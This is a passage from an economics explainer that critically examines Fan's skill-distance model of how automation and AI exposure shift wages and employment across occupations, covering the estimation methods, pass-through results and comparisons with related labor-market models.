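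Fan's proportions cannot capture this difference because they describe the mix of skills in a job, not the amount. Licensed practical nurses and textile machine operators both have a cognitive proportion of 0.52, though nursing may well demand more cognitive skill in total. In the model, a more demanding job can have a lower A, so fewer people choose it, but this doesn't make it more distant from other jobs.

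The same problem arises with seniority and pay. Chief executives have proportions of 0.71, 0.11 and 0.18, close to those of economists, yet few economists could become chief executives. Wages affect how attractive an occupation is, but a large pay gap between two occupations does not in itself make them distant. The proportions also leave out licenses and location. Paralegals and lawyers do related work, but only lawyers can represent clients in most courts, and a displaced factory worker's nearest suitable job may be in another state. Fan adds a switching cost between each pair of occupations only in a separate version of the model that follows workers over time.

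Some of these omissions distort the results more than others. Fan estimates the four parameters from actual changes in employment, so a barrier that discourages all moves equally should mostly lower the estimate of θ. Barriers between occupations with similar skills are more harmful. If a license keeps workers out of the occupation closest to theirs in skills, the model overstates how easily they can escape a fall in pay. If analytical and interpersonal talents tend to go together, the model understates how easily office workers can escape one by moving into jobs that involve dealing with people.

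## How are distance-based elasticities estimated, and how firm are the estimates?

Fan estimates θ and the three skill correlations by comparing how much automation lowered pay with how much employment fell in each of 306 American occupations. If employment falls a lot when similar jobs still pay well, but only a little when similar jobs lose pay too, the correlations must be high.

### From job descriptions to skill proportions

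The skill proportions ω come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of job descriptions. O*NET rates each occupation on several hundred characteristics, and Fan uses 218 of them. Fan reduces these to three scores with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of ratings that differ most between occupations. To give the scores a clear meaning, Fan lets mathematics affect only the cognitive score, mechanical knowledge only the manual score and social perceptiveness only the interpersonal score. The three scores explain 35.6, 15.2 and 6.9 percent of the variation in the ratings, or about 58 percent together.

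Each score then runs from 0 for the lowest occupation to 1 for the highest. Fan multiplies each score by the variation that skill explains, then divides by the sum of the three results. An occupation that scores 0.5 on all three skills therefore counts as 62 percent cognitive, 26 percent manual and 12 percent interpersonal. This weighting is why textile machine operators count as 52 percent cognitive, even though their manual score is about twice their cognitive score.

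In the model, these proportions represent the share of an occupation's productivity that comes from each skill. But a skill can vary a lot between job descriptions without much affecting who is good at a job. Other weights would change the distances between occupations, and Fan doesn't report how they would affect the estimates.

The other input is ChatGPT's exposure ratings. Only the ratings for conventional automation affect the elasticities, because AI had not yet changed pay or employment in the years the estimates cover. ChatGPT judged, for example, that conventional machines could remove finished items from a sewing machine but could not explain economic policy to the public.

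### Pay within the same job

The exposure scores don't reveal how much automation lowered pay. For this, Fan adapts a method from Guido Matias Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, which follows the same people in the same occupation over time. Cortes sorted occupations into three groups, while Fan uses the exposure score of each occupation:

ln(pay) = β · exposure + controls + a constant for each worker in each occupation

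The coefficient β can differ from year to year. The constant absorbs any permanent differences specific to a worker in a given occupation, so β depends only on how workers' pay changes while they stay in an occupation. If β is −0.4, pay in a fully exposed occupation has fallen about 33 percent since the base year relative to pay in an unexposed one.

The data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968, and cover 1976 to 2019. Pay in exposed and unexposed occupations moved together until 1985, and then the gap widened for decades. Pay often rises faster with experience in professional jobs than in manual ones, and a method that follows people within a job could mistake this for an effect of automation. The early years help to rule out this explanation, because it implies that the gap should have widened before 1985 too.

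The estimated wage effect shrinks by about a quarter when the estimation allows the pay advantage of education to change over time. Fan leaves this control out of the main estimates because new workers may respond to higher pay for graduates by studying longer and choosing different occupations. Those choices are part of the long-run response that θ should measure.

The decision affects the level of θ but not the comparison between models. Wage changes enter the employment formulas only as ŵ^θ, where ŵ is the ratio of the new wage to the old one. If the wage effect were a quarter smaller, θ would have to be a third larger to explain the same employment changes, rising from 1.10 to 1.47 in the distance-based model and from 3.12 to 4.16 in the uniform one. The correlations would stay the same.

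### Fitting the changes in employment

The share of workers in each occupation comes from census data for 1980 and 2000 and from a similar survey for 2010. Fan calculates these shares separately for men and women in four racial and ethnic categories (white, Black, Hispanic and other), which makes eight groups and 2,448 observations. The employment share of the most exposed occupations fell by about 63 percent relative to that of unexposed ones.

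Fan searches for the values of θ and the three correlations that best predict each group's employment shares in 2000. Fan calculates the predictions from the group's 1980 shares and the wage changes that exposure implies, using the shortcut described for the uniform model, adapted to correlated talents.

To measure the fit, Fan uses the Poisson deviance. With x for the actual share and x̂ for the predicted one, each observation adds

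2 · [x · ln(x / x̂) − (x − x̂)]

This is zero if the prediction is exact. The same percentage error counts ten times as much in an occupation that is ten times as large, so small occupations with erratic numbers have little influence. Demographic groups count equally whatever their size, because each group's shares add up to 1.

| | Uniform, 1980–2000 | Distance, 1980–2000 | Uniform, 1980–2010 | Distance, 1980–2010 |
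|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 3.12 (0.20) | 1.10 (0.23) | 2.85 (0.20) | 1.02 (0.50) |
| ρ, cognitive | 0 | 0.77 (0.13) | 0 | 0.76 (0.17) |
| ρ, interpersonal | 0 | 0.75 (0.13) | 0 | 0.72 (0.19) |
| ρ, manual | 0 | 0.48 (0.18) | 0 | 0.44 (0.23) |

(Standard errors are in parentheses. The uniform model sets the correlations to zero.)

For 1980 to 2000, the elasticity θ / (1−ρ) between occupations that use only the same skill is 4.8 for cognitive skill, 4.4 for interpersonal skill and 2.1 for manual skill.

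These elasticities are less precise than the correlations behind them, because a small change in ρ changes the elasticity a lot when ρ is close to 1. With θ at 1.10, moving the cognitive ρ by one standard error in either direction gives elasticities from 3.1 to 11. For manual skill, the range is 1.6 to 3.2. The estimates also give only weak evidence that cognitive skills transfer more easily than manual ones, since the two correlations differ by 0.29, or about 1.3 standard errors if the estimates are independent.

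Fan concludes that about two-thirds of substitution happens within skills, since 1.10 is about a third of 3.12. This compares elasticities from two different models, so it is only a rough guide to where people move. The data show only changes in employment shares, not individual moves. Many people working in 2000 were children in 1980, so θ reflects the choices of new workers as well as those of people who lost their jobs. A displaced worker in mid-career may have fewer options than the estimates suggest.

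### What separates θ from ρ

Suppose pay in manual jobs falls by 10 percent relative to cognitive jobs, and relative employment falls by 11 percent. θ is then 1.10. Suppose also that welders' pay falls by 10 percent relative to that of other manual workers, and their relative employment falls by 21 percent. The elasticity within manual skill is then 2.1, and ρ is 1 − 1.10 / 2.1, or 0.48. Real occupations combine skills, so all four numbers must be estimated together, but the estimates rely on the same two kinds of comparison.

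Demographic groups add information because they start out in different jobs. White men, many of whom worked in manual occupations, responded least to automation, and Fan links this to the low manual correlation. Women worked in a wider range of occupations, which helps more in estimating the correlations than in estimating θ.

These comparisons assume that automation changes pay in an occupation equally for every group. The wage effects for men and women are nearly the same. The evidence on race is thinner, because Fan excludes the wage survey's additional samples of low-income and immigrant families, while six of the eight groups in the employment data are not white. However, the results hardly change when the employment data include only white men and women. θ is then 1.07 (0.47), and the correlations are 0.78, 0.77 and 0.50.

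The estimate of θ for white women alone is 2.29, with a standard error of 2.08. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to above 6, so it includes both 1.10 and 3.12, and all three correlations are within two standard errors of zero. This sample can't distinguish the distance-based model from the uniform one. With data up to 2010, the estimate of θ is 1.97 (standard error 0.80), which still doesn't distinguish the two models.

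Fan gives two reasons for the high and imprecise estimate. Most of the information about θ comes from men, and many women were taking paid work for the first time, which gave them more freedom to choose an occupation. An estimate for men alone would help check the first reason, but Fan doesn't report one.

### Shifts in labor supply

The second reason reflects a larger problem, because the method assumes that the change in pay caused every change in employment related to exposure. Suppose pay in exposed occupations falls by 10 percent and employment there falls by 11 percent as a result, so θ is 1.1. If employment there falls by another 5 percent for reasons unrelated to pay, the estimate of θ will be 1.6. The exposure scores must therefore be unrelated to shifts in labor supply, meaning changes in which occupations people would choose at given wages.

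Fan defends this assumption in three ways. First, exposure reflects what machines can do rather than what workers want. Second, pay and employment fell together in exposed occupations, whereas pay would have risen if workers had lost interest in those jobs. Third, there was no gap in wage growth before 1985.

The joint fall in pay and employment is good evidence that demand for these workers fell, but supply could have shifted at the same time. The wage trends before 1985 don't rule this out, because a supply shift would show up most directly in employment. A better check would be whether employment in exposed occupations was already shrinking before automation spread, which Fan doesn't report. The employment data also start in 1980, so they include five years in which employment changed but relative pay, by Fan's estimates, did not.

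The net bias from supply shifts could make the estimate of θ too high or too low. If women entered the professions because discrimination declined, for example, employment moved toward less exposed occupations for reasons other than pay, which would raise the estimate. Immigration may have added workers to manual occupations even as pay there fell, which would lower the estimate by making workers look less mobile than they were.

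Other shocks to demand are less of a problem. If imports lowered pay in the same occupations as automation, the estimated wage effect of automation would include the effect of imports, but workers' response to lower pay would still identify the elasticities.

### Errors in the exposure scores

Fan compares ChatGPT's scores with several other measures. The AI scores have a correlation of 0.825 with those of Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who also had people and a language model rate tasks. But the elasticities depend on the automation scores, and the evidence for these is less exact because Fan shows the comparisons in graphs without giving correlations. The automation scores rise with an older index of how routine an occupation is and with the number of related automation patents. They also vary with pay in much the same way as Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure. Fan doesn't repeat the estimation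 with any of the other measures.

Random errors in the scores would have little effect on the uniform model's estimate of θ, because θ is the ratio of the measured effects of exposure on pay and on employment, and the errors weaken both by about the same proportion.

The effects of random errors in exposure don't cancel in the distance-based model. The errors average out across the many occupations that share a skill, but not between two individual occupations. Some of the predicted pay gaps between similar jobs therefore don't exist, and workers seem not to respond to them. If each occupation uses one skill, exposure varies as much between skills as within them, and a fifth of the variance within each skill is error, a true θ of 1.00 and a true ρ of 0.80 would appear as about 1.11 and 0.75. Random errors therefore make the labor market look more uniform than it is, and Fan's finding would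 be an understatement.

Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. ChatGPT might rate jobs partly by stereotype and exaggerate the difference between manual and cognitive work. If it overstated the average gap by a quarter, true values of 1.20 for θ and 0.70 for ρ would be estimated at about 1.09 and 0.76, and workers would seem more confined to their skill than they are.

The scores may also reflect hindsight. Fan's April 2025 draft, which already contains the main estimates, identifies the rater as GPT-4o. That model was trained on recent text, which probably includes accounts of which occupations declined after 1980. If it rates a job as easy to automate partly because the job has shrunk, the scores are not independent of the outcome they should explain.

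The task lists are recent too, so they may leave out work that machines took over long ago. Patents avoid this problem because they have dates. NBER's summary *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026) shows that the share of new patents related to manual tasks declined between 1850 and 2010, a change that a score without a date can't capture.

### Does distance fit better than a single elasticity?

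The uniform model is a special case of the distance-based one, so a formal comparison would be easy. The distance-based model has four free parameters instead of one, so its deviance must be at least as low, and the test is whether it is lower by more than chance would explain. On the scale that Fan uses for the standard errors, a fall of about 7.8 would be enough to reject the uniform model at the 5 percent level. The paper and its appendices do not include either model's deviance, any other measure of fit, or a joint test of the three correlations.

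Individually, the cognitive and interpersonal correlations are almost six standard errors from zero and the manual one is 2.7, which is strong evidence if the standard errors are right. But they may be too small. Something other than automation that changes an occupation probably affects several demographic groups at once, so the 2,448 observations contain less information than the same number of independent ones would. If all eight groups always moved together, the standard errors would be up to 2.8 times as large. The cognitive and interpersonal correlations would then be only about two standard errors from zero, and the manual one less than one. The wage effects are also estimates, which adds uncertainty about θ. Fan doesn't describe an adjustment for either problem.

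The estimates have also not been tested on data that the estimation did not use. The results for 1980–2010 are similar to those for 1980–2000, but the two periods share their first 20 years. A stricter test would use the estimates from 1980–2000 to predict employment changes from 2000 to 2010 and compare the errors with those of the uniform model.

Fan maps the occupations that the model treats as close substitutes. Production jobs form one cluster and professional jobs another, and the pattern is similar in 1980 and 2018. Fan takes this stability as support for the model. However, much of it results from using the same skill proportions, taken from a single edition of O*NET, in both years. Almost any positive correlations would place occupations with similar descriptions near each other.

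Workers' actual moves would be a more independent check, but Fan uses them only to estimate how fast people respond to pay. The data are yearly job changes between 15 clusters of occupations from 1976 to 2019. When a cluster's relative pay rises by 10 percent, the number of people who move to it, relative to those who stay where they are, rises by only about 0.7 percent in the same year (an elasticity of 0.071, with a standard error of 0.018). This calculation can't confirm the estimated correlations because it already uses them to adjust the moves. Comparing the results with those of other models that also allow elasticities to differ between occupations could help. One such model is in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025).

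## How much do estimated wage and employment effects change?

In Fan's calculations, replacing a single elasticity with elasticities based on skill distance raises the average pass-through of automation only from 0.30 to 0.35. For production and transport workers, whom automation hit hardest, it rises to between 0.40 and 0.45. The average rises less because pass-through falls in some other occupations, to as low as 0.20.

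Both models use the same σ of 1.34, so the differences come entirely from how workers respond. In the skill-distance model, their response depends on which occupations lose tasks together. Fan therefore needs a way to describe the pattern of a shock across 306 occupations.

### Splitting a shock into directions

Fan starts from a table of all the elasticities in the model, with a row and a column for each occupation. The table converts any set of wage changes into a set of employment changes, which usually has a different pattern across occupations. For example, if only bookkeepers' pay falls, employment falls in bookkeeping and rises in every other occupation, most of all in those with similar skills.

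For some lists of wage changes, however, employment changes in exactly the same proportions as wages. If pay rises by 1 percent in one occupation and falls by 2 percent in another, employment rises by e percent in the first and falls by 2e percent in the second, and so on down the list. Such a list is a direction, and e is its elasticity. (In mathematical terms, they are an eigenvector of the table and its eigenvalue.)

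With 306 occupations, there are 306 directions. In one of them, all wages change by the same percentage, so nobody has a reason to switch occupations and e is zero. In the earlier example with two office and two manual occupations, e is 1.10 for office work against manual work and 4.8 for bookkeeping against accounting.

The directions turn a shock into wage changes in four steps:

1. Express each occupation's shock as the wage change it would cause if nobody moved, d ln α / σ.
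2. Write this list of shocks as a sum of directions. There is only one way to do this.
3. Multiply the part in each direction by σ / (σ + e), the pass-through for that direction.
4. Add the parts up again to get each occupation's wage change.

The third step works because each direction behaves like the two-occupation labor market from the first section, with e in place of θ. In the uniform model, e is 3.12 in every direction except the one in which nobody moves, so the pattern of the shock does not affect pass-through.

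Suppose a shock would lower an occupation's relative wage by 15 percent if no workers changed occupations. If 10 percentage points of this lie in a direction with an e of 1.9 and 5 points in one with an e of 4.5, the wage falls by about 5.3 percent and pass-through is 0.35. If instead 5 points lie in the first direction and 10 in the second, the wage falls by about 4.4 percent and pass-through is 0.29.

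### Where automation and AI fall

The elasticity is lowest when wages in manual jobs with little cognitive content and wages in cognitive jobs with little manual content move in opposite directions. It is then between 1.8 and 2.0, depending on the year. This is higher than the 1.10 for moves across a skill boundary because most occupations mix skills, so even workers at opposite ends have some jobs in common.

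Fan finds that this one direction accounts for 23 percent of the variance in automation exposure and 44 percent of the variance in AI exposure. If exposure were random, each direction would account for about a third of one percent on average. Exposure to both technologies therefore closely follows the divide that workers find hardest to cross, though the two technologies affect opposite sides of it. Pass-through in this direction is between 0.40 and 0.43.

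These percentages describe the pattern of exposure, which Fan treats as proportional to the wage changes that a technology causes. The demand shock needed to produce a given wage change is proportional to 1 + e / σ, so it is larger where workers move easily. The lowest direction therefore accounts for less of the demand shock than of exposure. For example, it accounts for 44 percent of AI exposure, but would account for about 30 percent of the demand shock if the rest of the exposure had an e of 3.

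This matters for Fan's comparison of technology with Chinese imports and population aging, because those two shocks are already measured as shifts in demand. Even without a correction, the largest component of the import shock, with an e of 2.1, has a pass-through of 0.39, barely lower than technology's. Fan argues that displaced factory workers could move to service jobs with similar skills, but this component offers little evidence that the import shock is easier to escape. The case that technology is unusually hard to escape therefore depends mainly on the comparison with aging, where much of the shock has a pass-through below 0.35.

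The pattern also differs between men and women, since they work in different occupations. For men, 31 percent of the variance in automation exposure lies in the lowest direction, compared with 10 percent for women. The largest component for women, at 27 percent, has an e of 2.15. For AI, the shares in the lowest direction are 51 percent for men and 34 percent for women. Fan describes AI's effect on men and women as similar, but by this measure men have noticeably fewer options for moving to less exposed occupations.

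### Pass-through in each occupation

The table applies Fan's pass-through figures to an occupation that loses 20 percent of its tasks. This loss would lower the occupation's wage by 14.9 percent if no workers switched occupations. All wage changes are relative to the average wage.

| | Pass-through | Wage change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform model, every occupation | 0.30 | −4.5% |
| Skill distance, average for automation | 0.353 | −5.3% |
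| Skill distance, average for AI | 0.367 | −5.5% |
| Lowest occupations | 0.20 | −3.0% |
| Production and transport, automation | 0.40 to 0.45 | −6.0% to −6.7% |
| Highest occupations | 0.50 | −7.5% |

A single elasticity is adequate for estimating how unequal wages become on average. Lowering it from 3.12 to 2.45 would reproduce the average pass-through for automation exactly. But no single value can reproduce both 0.20 and 0.50, so the uniform model poorly predicts which workers lose most. It understates a production worker's loss by up to a third.

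Some occupations have a higher pass-through than any direction with a positive e. This can happen when an occupation belongs to a hard-hit group but loses less than its closest neighbors. Suppose that, if nobody moved, the shock to the whole group would lower the occupation's wage by 12 percent and its advantage over its neighbors would raise the wage by 2 percent, for a net shock of 10 percent. Most of the advantage disappears because displaced workers from neighboring occupations move in. With an e of 1.9 for the group shock and 4.5 for the advantage over neighbors, the wage falls by 4.5 percent, so pass-through is 0.45.

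For AI, pass-through is about 0.35 in the most exposed occupations and 0.40 to 0.45 in the least exposed ones, where demand rises relative to the average. Displaced office workers can't easily enter manual jobs, so relative pay in those jobs rises more than employment does. Within cognitive work, by contrast, the model assumes that people move easily between jobs, and exposure ranges from 0.28 for chief executives to 0.86 for economists.

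Fan calls the least exposed occupations "AI-complementary", but the exposure scores only measure how much of their work AI could do, not whether it makes these workers more useful. The figures are relative to the average wage, so they are also consistent with real pay stagnating in these jobs while it falls elsewhere.

Fan gives no margin of error for pass-through, but the standard error of θ provides a rough one. If the skill correlations stay the same, every e is proportional to θ. Varying θ by two standard errors on either side of its estimate of 1.10 gives an e between 1.1 and 2.7 for the lowest direction, and a pass-through between 0.33 and 0.55. The pass-through range is above the uniform model's 0.30, but only slightly at its lower end.

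The choice of control variables matters about as much as the average difference between the two structures. Allowing the pay advantage of education to change over time raises both estimates of θ by a third. This would lower pass-through from 0.41 to about 0.35 in the lowest direction, and from 0.30 to about 0.24 in the uniform model.

Fan's September 2025 draft gave the range as 25 to 45 percent. The December version widened it to 20 to 50 percent, although the estimated elasticities were the same in both drafts.

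### The same wages, different shocks

Both models use the same wage changes, which Fan calculates from data by multiplying each occupation's exposure by the estimated effect of exposure on pay up to 2010. Fan then uses each model to calculate how employment responds, and infers the size of the demand shock from the wage and employment changes together. The results therefore don't show that automation lowered production workers' pay more than economists had thought.

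Suppose an occupation's relative wage has fallen by 10 percent. With a uniform elasticity of 3.12, its employment must have fallen by about 31 percent, and the wage would have fallen by 33 percent if nobody had moved. If substitution instead depends on skill distance and the pass-through is 0.45, the same wage decline implies that employment fell by only 16 percent and that the wage would have fallen by 22 percent if nobody had moved.

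The distance-based model therefore implies that past shocks to the hardest-hit occupations were smaller. It predicts larger wage losses only when the shock is the same in both models. For example, with a pass-through of 0.45, Fan's 30 percent shock from the first section lowers pay by 13.5 percent instead of 9 percent. This is the relevant comparison for a forecaster who knows how many tasks a new technology will take over and wants to predict the effect on pay.

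The models predict different employment changes, which can be tested against census counts of workers in each occupation. Fan's charts show larger changes under the uniform model than under the distance-based one, especially in occupations that lose pay, and Fan concludes that the uniform model overstates them. But the charts compare the two models only with each other. Plotting the actual changes alongside both predictions would show whether employment in heavily exposed manual jobs fell by less than a single elasticity implies.

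Fan assumes that a given exposure to AI lowers relative pay by as much as the same exposure to automation did by 2010. The results therefore show how the effects of a shock with this pattern would divide between wages and employment, but they don't forecast how far AI will lower pay.

The size of the assumed wage effect has little influence on this division, but its pattern across occupations has a large influence. If AI makes existing tools cheaper without taking tasks away, pay could rise in some exposed occupations and fall in others, depending on whether m is above or below σ. Pay changes would then follow the divide between cognitive and manual work less closely, and more workers would have a good alternative in an occupation similar to their own.

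### What workers recover by moving

Pass-through describes the wage in an occupation, but workers who leave for a better-paid one avoid part of the loss. When many workers move, the average loss is smaller than the fall in the occupation's wage. The combined gain from these moves grows roughly with the square of the pay gap between the old occupation and the alternatives, because with a wider gap more people move and each of them gains more. The gain is small if the closest alternatives have lost pay too.

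Fan calculates the gain for workers whose occupation's relative wage falls by 0.40 in logarithms, or 33 percent.

| | Share of the loss recovered | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 30% | 24% |
| Skill distance, AI | 27% | 25% |
| Skill distance, automation | 20% | 27% |

Workers hit by automation recover less because manual skills transfer poorly between occupations and because similar manual jobs lost pay as well. Similar jobs also lose pay for workers exposed to AI, but their skills transfer more easily. Fan stresses that the uniform model overstates the recovery from automation by half. This changes the estimated loss little, since most of the loss remains in either model and the remaining losses differ by only three percentage points (last column).

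All three recovery rates may be too high. Fan's formula counts the full pay gap between the two occupations as the gain for everyone who moves. But in the model, people chose their old job because they were better suited to it, and they give up that advantage when they move. Their gains range from nearly the whole gap, for someone who was almost indifferent between the jobs, to almost nothing, for someone who only just decides to move. When the gap is small, the average gain is about half of it. Correcting this would lower the recovery rates in both models, so it would change the comparison between them less than the rates themselves.

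Fan uses a measure without this problem to compare eight demographic groups. After automation, moving between occupations raised each group's average pay by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in the distance-based model and by 1.1 to 1.6 percent in the uniform model. The uniform model overstates the gain most for white men (1.6 percent instead of 1.3) and understates it for most groups of women.

These differences are small compared with the differences in exposure. If nobody had moved, Black men's average pay would have fallen by about 5 percent relative to white men's, and Hispanic men's by about 4 percent. The choice between the two structures therefore hardly changes the estimated effect of automation on pay gaps between these groups, each of which works in a wide range of occupations.

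### When ability raises output

The results so far assume that talent makes a job easier without raising output. If it raises output instead, the selection correction described earlier lowers the uniform model's response from 3.12 to 2.12 and raises its pass-through to 0.387.

In the distance-based model, the correction lowers e by exactly 1 in every direction where e is positive, whatever the skill correlations are. Pass-through changes most where e was low. It rises from 0.41 to 0.60 where e was 1.9, but only from 0.23 to 0.28 where e was 4.5.

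Fan finds that pass-through then ranges from 0.20 to 0.70 across occupations and is mostly between 0.60 and 0.65 for heavily exposed ones. If one of these heavily exposed occupations lost 20 percent of its tasks, its relative wage per unit of effective labor would fall by 9 to 10 percent, compared with 5.8 percent in the uniform model. The choice of structure therefore changes the estimated wage effect more in this version than in the main one.

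Fan treats the main results as a lower bound for this reason. The evidence on selection suggests that the truth lies between the two versions, because the departure of less productive workers hid about half of the fall in pay. If half of an occupation's effective labor came from people whose talent raises output, each e would fall by 0.5. Pass-through would then be about 0.49 in the lowest direction and 0.34 in the uniform model.

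However, the upper end of the range is sensitive to error in the estimate of θ. When talent raises output for everyone, the elasticity across skill boundaries is θ − 1, and θ is estimated at 1.10, so the elasticity is 0.10. The standard error of θ is 0.23, so an estimate one standard error lower would be 0.87, and this version of the model doesn't work when θ is below 1.

### How quickly workers move

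These elasticities describe changes over 20 or 30 years. Over shorter periods, few people change occupation, so a shock changes wages more. To study these shorter periods, Fan builds a yearly version of the model, in which workers weigh the wages they expect in each occupation over the following years against the difficulty of switching. Fan estimates it from the yearly moves between 15 clusters of occupations mentioned in the previous section, because the survey that records these moves is too small to treat 306 occupations separately.

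The yearly elasticity is about 0.07, with estimates between 0.063 and 0.080 depending on the method. It measures how moves respond to a pay difference that lasts a single year, while the long-run θ of 1.10 measures how employment responds to a lasting difference, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

A permanent raise leads many more people to move than a temporary one. Workers in the model value each year's pay at 96 percent of the previous year's, so a permanent raise is worth up to 25 times as much to them as a one-year raise. A permanent 10 percent raise could therefore increase the number of people moving into a cluster by up to 18 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for a one-year raise.

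Even then, employment changes slowly, because few people move in any one year. If newcomers normally make up 5 percent of a cluster, an 18 percent increase in newcomers adds only about 1 percent to its employment in the first year. Employment also rises because some workers who would have left stay.

Grouping occupations into 15 clusters makes workers' moves between occupations look slower than they are. Fan puts occupations with similar skills in the same cluster, so many of the easiest moves happen within a cluster and aren't counted. Fan acknowledges that this lowers the estimate. The simulations use the same clusters, so they describe moves between broad kinds of work better than moves to a similar job.

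Fan first applies the yearly model to automation since 1985, choosing the demand shocks so that the model's wages follow the actual path of wages. Employment absorbed about two thirds of the shock and wages about one third. This is close to the long-run result because automation spread gradually enough for workers to adjust.

Workers also recovered about half of their wage losses by moving, compared with 20 percent in the model without time. The recovery is larger mainly because workers in the yearly model draw new productivity scores every year, so a welder who would make a poor accountant this year may make a good one next year. Fan notes that moving would cost workers more if their talents were permanent. The estimate of one half is therefore probably too high for someone with decades of experience in one occupation.

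In a second scenario, AI's effect on demand becomes as large as automation's by 2030. Employment absorbs less than a third of the shock at first, and absorbing another third takes decades. Workers recover about a third of their wage losses by moving. The relative wage of an occupation that loses 20 percent of its tasks would initially fall by at least 10 percent. If employment eventually absorbed two thirds of the shock, the loss would shrink to about 5 percent.

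The speed of adoption thus changes the early wage loss more than the choice between a single elasticity and skill distance changes the long-run loss. Fan attributes the slow adjustment partly to AI's concentration in similar occupations, but doesn't run the rapid-adoption scenario with a single elasticity. That version would also produce large early losses if so few people moved each year, so we can't tell from the scenario how much distance contributes.

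### Older workers and new entrants

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) provide historical evidence in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that distance between skills slows adjustment. In the United States, they compare the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of information and communication technology (ICT) after 1980. They classify an occupation as exposed if many of its workers were in industries that used the new technology heavily. The most exposed occupations included machinists and toolmakers in the first period, and scientists and managers in the second.

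Both technologies raised demand for the exposed occupations. After 1900, men quickly moved into manufacturing occupations, and relative pay there changed little. After 1980, relative pay in ICT-intensive occupations rose quickly, but their relative employment didn't grow until after 2000. All of that growth came from younger men, whereas older and younger men had contributed about equally in the earlier period.

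The two periods also differed in skill distance. In 1900, older workers in other occupations did tasks fairly similar to those in manufacturing, whereas in 1980 the tasks of older workers outside ICT-intensive occupations had less in common with the work inside them. Adão and colleagues also find that, for the same exposure, occupations with tasks further from the rest of the economy had smaller changes in employment and larger changes in pay. This supports the central idea of distance-based models without relying on Fan's skill proportions or exposure scores.

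To explain the difference, Adão and colleagues build a model with two elasticities. The short-run elasticity describes how many existing workers move when relative pay changes, and it is lower when the new work requires unfamiliar skills. The long-run elasticity also includes young people, who choose which skills to learn based on pay over their whole career. For ICT, Adão and colleagues set the short-run elasticity to zero because older workers didn't move. Raising only this elasticity makes the model reproduce the faster transition after 1900.

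With a short-run elasticity of 3 instead of zero, the welfare loss from slow adjustment falls by a third. The economy benefits from the new technology sooner, and more of the gain goes to people who are already working.

In Fan's model, skill distance permanently limits how many people cross a skill boundary, whereas in Adão and colleagues' model it mainly delays the change. When existing workers can't move, relative pay rises further, and more young people train for the better-paid work. Fan's θ doesn't show which account is right, because it combines existing workers' moves with new workers' choices over 20 years. If Adão and colleagues are right, Fan's estimates overstate older workers' chances of escaping a shock in the first years and may be too pessimistic about the labor market a generation later.

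This evidence covers only men and only two transitions, and the labor markets of 1900 and 1980 differed in many ways besides skill distance. It also concerns occupations that technology helped, whereas Fan studies occupations that lost work. An older worker who wouldn't retrain for a better-paid job might retrain after losing their current job.

*Occupation Mobility, Human Capital and the Aggregate Consequences of Task-Biased Innovations* (Dvorkin and Monge-Naranjo, 2019) models how workers accumulate skills over their careers, which Fan's yearly model leaves out. A worker's choice of occupation therefore affects later earnings, even after a technology changes. Fan omits skill accumulation to keep substitution between occupations flexible, partly because tracking individual skills would require data on many people over many years. A model with both features would better estimate what displaced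 workers lose, since the most experienced workers may lose the most by moving.

Levy Yeyati (2026) argues in *Too Fast to Adjust* that faster adoption could also do permanent harm. In that model, displaced workers need retraining, but only a limited number can retrain at once. Most find a place if adoption is gradual, but if the same number lose their jobs within a few years, queues form, and some become discouraged and leave the labor force for good. Two economies that end up with the same level of automation can therefore fare very differently. Fan's rapid-AI scenario can't capture this, because everyone in it keeps working and the excess wage losses gradually fade.

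## How does competition for tasks spread a shock between groups of workers?

Displaced workers can push down other people's pay without anyone changing occupation. If automation lowers the pay of young high-school graduates, a warehouse that uses older workers to check deliveries may now find younger ones cheaper. Older workers' pay then falls too, even though no machine has taken over any of their tasks.

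In Teulings's and Ocampo's models, workers compete for tasks in this way, but a researcher using these models needs to know how productive every type of worker is at every task. Acemoglu and colleagues show that for small shocks, the researcher only needs to know how strongly each group of workers competes with each of the others. They define groups by education, gender, age, race and whether people were born in the United States. Adults can't easily change these characteristics, so the main model holds the size of each group fixed, and employers adjust by reassigning tasks between groups.

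### Close competitors only at the margin

Employers give each task to whichever group of workers can do it at the lowest cost, so any two groups are perfect substitutes within a single task. But each group specializes in the tasks where its advantage is greatest, so a group whose pay falls takes over only the tasks it was already close to winning. This makes the groups imperfect substitutes across the whole economy.

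Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of workers and a line of tasks from x = 0 to x = 1. A low-skill worker produces (1 − x)^(1/κ) in task x, and a high-skill worker produces x^(1/κ). At equal pay, each group does half the tasks. If low-skill pay is 10 percent below high-skill pay, the low-skill group does 53 percent of the tasks when κ is 1 and 60 percent when κ is 4. When κ is high, a worker's productivity differs little from task to task, so a small pay gap moves many tasks between the groups.

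For any two groups, 1 and 2, the elasticity of substitution is

σ₁₂ = λ + n₁₂ / s₂

Here n₁₂ is the percentage by which group 1's share of tasks grows when group 2's wage rises by 1 percent, and s₂ is group 2's share of national income. λ reflects producers who use more of the tasks that group 1 already does. The other term reflects employers who move marginal tasks from group 2 to group 1. Dividing by s₂ corrects for size, since a large group has more tasks to lose. In the example with a line of tasks, λ is 1 and the elasticity is 1 + κ.

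### When all groups are equally similar

With more than two groups, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a case in which each group's productivity in each task comes from a Fréchet distribution, with κ again measuring how little productivity varies. The correlation ρ has a different meaning here than in Fan's model. There it linked one person's talents for different occupations, while here it links different groups' productivity in the same task. The elasticity is

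σ₁₂ = λ + [κ/(1−ρ) + 1 − λ] = 1 + κ/(1−ρ)

λ cancels, so in this case the elasticity between tasks cannot be inferred from the elasticity between groups. If κ is 1, the elasticity between groups is 2 when ρ is 0, 3 when ρ is 0.5 and 6 when ρ is 0.8.

A higher correlation thus makes every pair of groups closer substitutes by the same amount. Young graduates compete as strongly with older people who left school at 16 as with older graduates, and a shock to one group changes the pay of all the others by the same percentage. As in Fan's model with a single skill, correlation makes some pairs closer substitutes than others only if it is stronger for those pairs.

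### Rounds of competition

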